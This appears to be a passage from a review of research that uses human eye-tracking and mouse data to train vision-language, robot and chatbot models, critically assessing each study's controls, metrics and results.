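Zhou and colleagues came closest when they removed the green backdrop used behind the robot's workspace during data collection. The success rate at stacking bowls fell from 38% to 22% for the policy without gaze, but only from 72% to 66% for the policy with the crosshair. This suggests that the crosshair made the policy less dependent on an irrelevant background, although the two drops differ by only five attempts out of 50. They didn't repeat the test with the attention loss.

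Another test switched the instruction between red and yellow bowls while keeping the scene the same. The attention maps changed most in the crosshair policy and least in the policy without gaze, but this again measures attention, not reliance. Drawing the crosshair on a bowl of the wrong color would have shown directly whether the robot follows the instruction or the mark.

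## Visual reasoning models trained on traces built from gaze

Pani and colleagues used gaze to train a model's attention, as did *ChartGaze*. Sarch and colleagues instead trained a model on written reasoning built from recorded fixations, with no loss on attention.

### From fixations to written steps

The recordings come from 58 people who solved 7,109 problems in front of a laboratory eye tracker. They counted objects in 2,652 trials, answered questions about charts in 2,312 and searched crowded images for a detail in 2,145. They could zoom in on the spot they were looking at and leave markers on objects they had already counted. Sarch and colleagues kept 698 trials for evaluation and used the rest for training.

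An annotating model, Qwen3.5-122B, received the image, the question and a list of fixation points, but not the correct answer. For each problem, it generated 25 candidate traces whose reasoning steps each refer to a point in the image. The researchers then used the same model to filter out traces that were wrong, repetitive or self-contradictory.

One question asked which way a person in a yellow and blue shirt was facing. An invented trace in the required format, with coordinates from 0 to 1,000, might be:

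> Nobody in the group by the entrance (220, 610) is wearing yellow and blue. The person beside the railing (700, 480) has a yellow and blue shirt. The face (705, 430) points toward the left edge of the image. Answer: left.

Sarch and colleagues varied how the annotating model had to use the fixations. In one version it had to write a step for every fixation, and in another it chose a subset and could cite only those points. In the version they recommend, the Gaze-Guided Reasoner (GGR), the fixations were only a hint about where to look. They prompted the model to place each point on the visible evidence, add points where needed, and trust the image if the fixations conflicted with it.

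They fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B on each set of traces. Most of the resulting models then went through reinforcement learning on about 117,000 other questions, with no gaze data. The reward depended almost entirely on the answer, but a response earned nothing unless it included at least one valid point. The point did not have to be in the right place.

### Measuring agreement with gaze

The gaze-alignment score compares the points a model writes with the places where people looked. It puts a Gaussian blob on each of the model's $M$ points $p_k$, mixes in a uniform background $u$, and measures the resulting density at each of the $N$ human fixations $h_j$:

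$$q(x) = (1-\epsilon)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k} \mathcal{N}(x;\, p_k, \sigma^2 I) + \epsilon u \qquad A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j} \log_2 \frac{q(h_j)}{u}$$

A score of zero means the points predict fixations no better than a uniform map does, and each additional bit doubles the typical density at a fixation. Suppose a model writes one point, $\sigma$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.4. A fixation exactly on the point scores 3.3 bits and one far away scores −1.3, so the average for a person who looked once at each place is 1.0. Using half of a person's fixations to predict the other half gives a score of 1.97. The score does not depend on the order or duration of fixations.

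### Accuracy and alignment rank the versions differently

Accuracy in the table is the average over six benchmarks, two for each kind of task. Alignment is in bits per fixation.

| Training traces | Accuracy after fine-tuning (%) | Alignment | Accuracy after reinforcement learning (%) | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 55.5 | 0.46 | – | – |
| Raw fixations and speech | 50.2 | 0.96 | 63.3 | 1.02 |
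| Every fixation | 55.9 | 1.04 | 65.3 | 1.03 |
| Every fixation, shuffled | 55.8 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Subset of fixations | 62.8 | 0.82 | 67.3 | 0.99 |
| No gaze | 64.2 | 0.71 | 68.8 | 0.99 |
| Flexible guide (GGR) | 65.3 | 0.84 | 68.8 | 1.15 |
| Flexible guide, shuffled | 63.4 | 0.68 | – | – |

Training on traces that explained every fixation produced the highest alignment with gaze after fine-tuning but hardly any gain in accuracy over the original model. Shuffling fixations between problems gave the same accuracy, even though it reduced alignment to almost nothing. Agreement with gaze is therefore a poor guide to accuracy here, as it was for VQA models.

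Sarch and colleagues think copying every fixation also copies the rechecking that people do because their memory is limited. After reinforcement learning, the share of traces that re-examined earlier observations was 54.8 percentage points higher than for the original model, and these traces often looped.

The annotation procedure may also explain some of the gap. For the every-fixation and subset versions, the annotating model worked in three stages, describing each fixated region before it wrote the trace. For GGR and the no-gaze version, it wrote the trace in one step. The comparison between GGR and the no-gaze version is the best controlled in the table because their prompts differ little except in the fixations.

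GGR's advantage in that comparison is 1.1 points. Most of it comes from visual search, where accuracy rose from 49.9% to 52.9%. Accuracy rose 0.7 points on counting and fell 0.5 on charts. This pattern makes sense, because knowing where people looked should help most when the difficulty is finding something. But the published error margins cover repeated evaluations of a trained model, not repeated training, and a one-point difference could easily be due to variation between training runs. Learning from the larger model's reasoning, without gaze data, had already added 8.7 points to the original model's score.

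The shuffled version of GGR scored 1.9 points below GGR and 0.8 below the no-gaze version, which is some evidence that the content of the gaze matters. Its alignment stayed close to the no-gaze level, so the annotating model probably ignored most of the misleading fixations, as its prompt instructed. Shuffling is therefore a weaker test here than in the every-fixation version, where the model had to explain every point it received.

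Sarch and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B and MiMo-VL 7B. GGR again beat the subset version, which beat the every-fixation version. The results for these models don't include a version without gaze, so they don't show whether GGR's small lead over that version holds for them too.

Reinforcement learning, which used about 18 times as many questions as fine-tuning, removed that lead, and both versions ended at 68.8%. It also raised the no-gaze model's alignment from 0.71 to 0.99. This increase was twice the gain that GGR's traces had produced over the no-gaze traces in fine-tuning. A model can evidently learn to point where people look just by being trained to answer correctly. Part of the increase reflects wider coverage, since the share of human fixations near one of the no-gaze model's points rose from 38% to 52%. For GGR, that share rose from 42% to 60%.

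### Better-placed points and different reasoning

GGR's points were more accurate even after the tie in accuracy. Sarch and colleagues picked one point at random from each response to 1,500 questions. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model, the image, a marked crop and the surrounding text. The model judged whether the point was on, near or off the thing described, and whether the image supported the claim.

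| Judgment | No gaze (%) | GGR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Point on or near target, after fine-tuning | 68.3 | 72.7 |
| Point on or near target, after reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 84.1 |
| Also a supported claim, after fine-tuning | 58.7 | 63.3 |
| Also a supported claim, after reinforcement learning | 70.5 | 74.9 |

Two people checked 100 of these judgments without knowing which model had written the response. Each agreed with GPT-6.1 Sol on 90% of the points, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 for one person and 0.56 for the other. The judgments of the claims are less reliable than those of the points. The two people agreed with each other on 91% of the claims, but kappa was only 0.28, which can happen when nearly every claim gets the same verdict.

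Sarch and colleagues also used Qwen3.5-122B to count several kinds of reasoning behavior in the traces from the 698 held-out trials. Compared with the original model, exploration of different regions rose by 3.9 percentage points in GGR and 1.0 in the no-gaze model. The two models differed much more in other behaviors. Breaking the task into steps rose by 18.7 points in GGR and fell by 4.1 in the no-gaze model, while checking a result already reached fell by 6.6 in GGR and rose by 25.7 in the no-gaze model. Sarch and colleagues conclude that GGR explores more before it answers, while the no-gaze model answers quickly and then verifies. These counts describe what the models wrote, which may not match how they processed the image.

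### What a well-placed point leaves open

A point on the right object shows that the model can locate what it is describing, but not that its answer depended on that object. The model can use the whole image at every word, so it could recognize at once that the person in the yellow and blue shirt is facing left, then write a search that leads to that conclusion. The reward encourages the model to write at least one point, whether or not the point helps.

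Sarch and colleagues show a few examples in which GGR's attention concentrates on a location while the model writes that location's coordinates. This may explain how the model chose the coordinates, but not how it chose the answer. They did not run an occlusion test on the areas around the cited points. Another useful test would be to replace a claim partway through the trace with a false one, such as that a face points right, and check whether the final answer changes to match.

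### Radiologists' gaze as a sequence of patches

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Gaze*, kept the order of fixations without turning them into text. They had Qwen2.5-VL 7B begin each answer about a chest X-ray with four special tokens, and trained the model's states at those tokens to predict the sequence of image patches the radiologist had viewed. They then trained it to report whether each of 14 findings was present.

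Their controls are among the best in this literature. One replaced the patches with random ones, and another permuted the lists of patches. They also tested the model on three outside datasets without further training. Kittisut and colleagues had run this kind of test earlier, but without a random control.

| Gaze target | AUC, same dataset | Accuracy, CheXpert (%) | Accuracy, RSNA (%) | Accuracy, SIIM-ACR (%) |
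|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.60 | 55.62 | 68.83 | 60.03 |
| Random patches | 86.45 | 56.17 | 69.06 | 60.31 |
| Permuted lists | 88.51 | 59.33 | 73.97 | 61.62 |
| Recorded gaze | 90.17 | 62.45 | 76.61 | 64.07 |

Random patches slightly hurt performance on the original dataset and added at most 0.6 points elsewhere, so the extra training task alone doesn't explain the gain of 4 to 8 points on outside data. Li and colleagues attribute the gap between recorded and permuted gaze to the order in which radiologists gather evidence. If they're right, the locations account for roughly 40% to 65% of the gain on outside data and the order accounts for the rest. But they don't report how much results vary between training runs, and the gap is only 1.7 points on the original dataset. They also didn't test whether the diagnosis depends on the patches the four tokens predict. The final classifier reads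 the state of a later token, which can also draw on the rest of the image.

### A listener's gaze as a reward

Gaze can also show whether someone has understood a description. In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (Wright and Suhr, 2026), the vision-language model Molmo learns to describe an object so that a listener can pick it out. During training, the listener is a second model that has learned from 16,982 recordings to predict where people look as they hear each word.

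One of the rewards pays for progress toward the object. If $d(g_t, b)$ is the distance from the listener's gaze to the object's box after word $t$, the reward for that word is

$$r_t = \frac{d(g_{t-1}, b) - d(g_t, b)}{d(g_0, b)}$$

If the gaze starts 300 pixels from the box, moves to 100 pixels away after "man" and enters the box after "pink", the two words get 0.67 and 0.33. Further words get 0 if the gaze stays in the box.

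As a control, Wright and Suhr used the same rewards with an ordinary Molmo that had never trained on gaze as the listener. After each word, this model pointed to its best guess. They then tested the descriptions on people.

| Reward | Listener in training | People found the object (%) | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Molmo) | – | 75.2 | 15.4 |
| Progress toward the object | Gaze | 75.5 | 4.0 |
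| Progress toward the object | No gaze | 73.9 | 4.4 |
| Any look or guess inside the box | Gaze | 80.0 | 9.5 |
| Any look or guess inside the box | No gaze | 85.0 | 24.4 |
| Correct final guess | No gaze | 86.0 | 18.1 |
| Human descriptions | – | 92.5 | 3.4 |

The paper's summary reports together that success rose to 80.0% and length fell to 4.0 words, but these figures come from different models. The four-word descriptions are short mostly because of the reward, since the listener without gaze produced descriptions almost as short and nearly as successful. With the looser reward, gaze made descriptions clearly shorter, but people found the object less often, so whether this is an improvement depends on how much brevity matters.

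### Reading times as a reward

Galliamov, Titov and Pershin (2025), in *Enhancing RLHF with Human Gaze Modeling*, trained chatbots with a gaze-based reward model like that of Lopez-Cardona and colleagues. They also tried a method that leaves the reward model alone and divides its single score $R$ among the response's tokens, giving more to those with a longer predicted reading time $t_i$:

$$r_i = R \cdot \frac{e^{t_i}}{\sum_j e^{t_j}}$$

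With a LLaMA model, the score leveled off after 22 training steps instead of 41 when the reward was divided this way, and after 28 with the gaze-based reward model. With Mistral, both methods cut the number of steps from 53 to about 30. A separate reward model scored final quality about the same with or without gaze.

Dividing a reward among tokens can speed up training even without gaze data. Galliamov and colleagues cite earlier work that did this using the reward model's own attention. They didn't compare their method with that one, or with dividing the reward evenly or randomly, so their faster training may have little to do with how people read.

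### Gaze recorded while people choose

Bondar and colleagues added gaze to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Their pairs consisted of a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical version of it, and they had recordings of people reading each. Their extra loss multiplies the similarity of the model's representations of the two sentences by the distance $\lVert \Delta \rVert$ between two readers' eye-movement measurements:

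$$\ell = \cos(h_1, h_0)\,\lVert \Delta \rVert$$

The loss pushes the representations apart, and pushes harder when reading behavior differed more. But a distance is never negative, so the loss separates every pair to some degree, even if the readers differed only in their usual reading speed. Replacing the distance with a constant would be a good control.

For chatbots, the most direct evidence comes from Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*. They used webcams and mouse tracking to record online workers as they questioned chatbots and rated the responses.

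On 695 comparisons between two responses, models that saw only the text predicted the preferred one about 55% of the time, hardly better than chance. A classifier that also received features of the gaze and mouse recordings reached 64%. That figure is probably somewhat too high, because Chang and colleagues picked the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons they tested the classifier on.

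Removing the mouse data hurt the classifier more than removing the gaze data. Gaze mattered more for short responses, which people can read without scrolling. For longer ones, the mouse has to be over the text to scroll it, so its position already tracks what the person is reading. When the researchers used the classifier's predictions to train eight language models with DPO, response quality improved by 0.35, compared with 0.12 for predictions from text alone. They don't separate the contributions of gaze and mouse data to that improvement.
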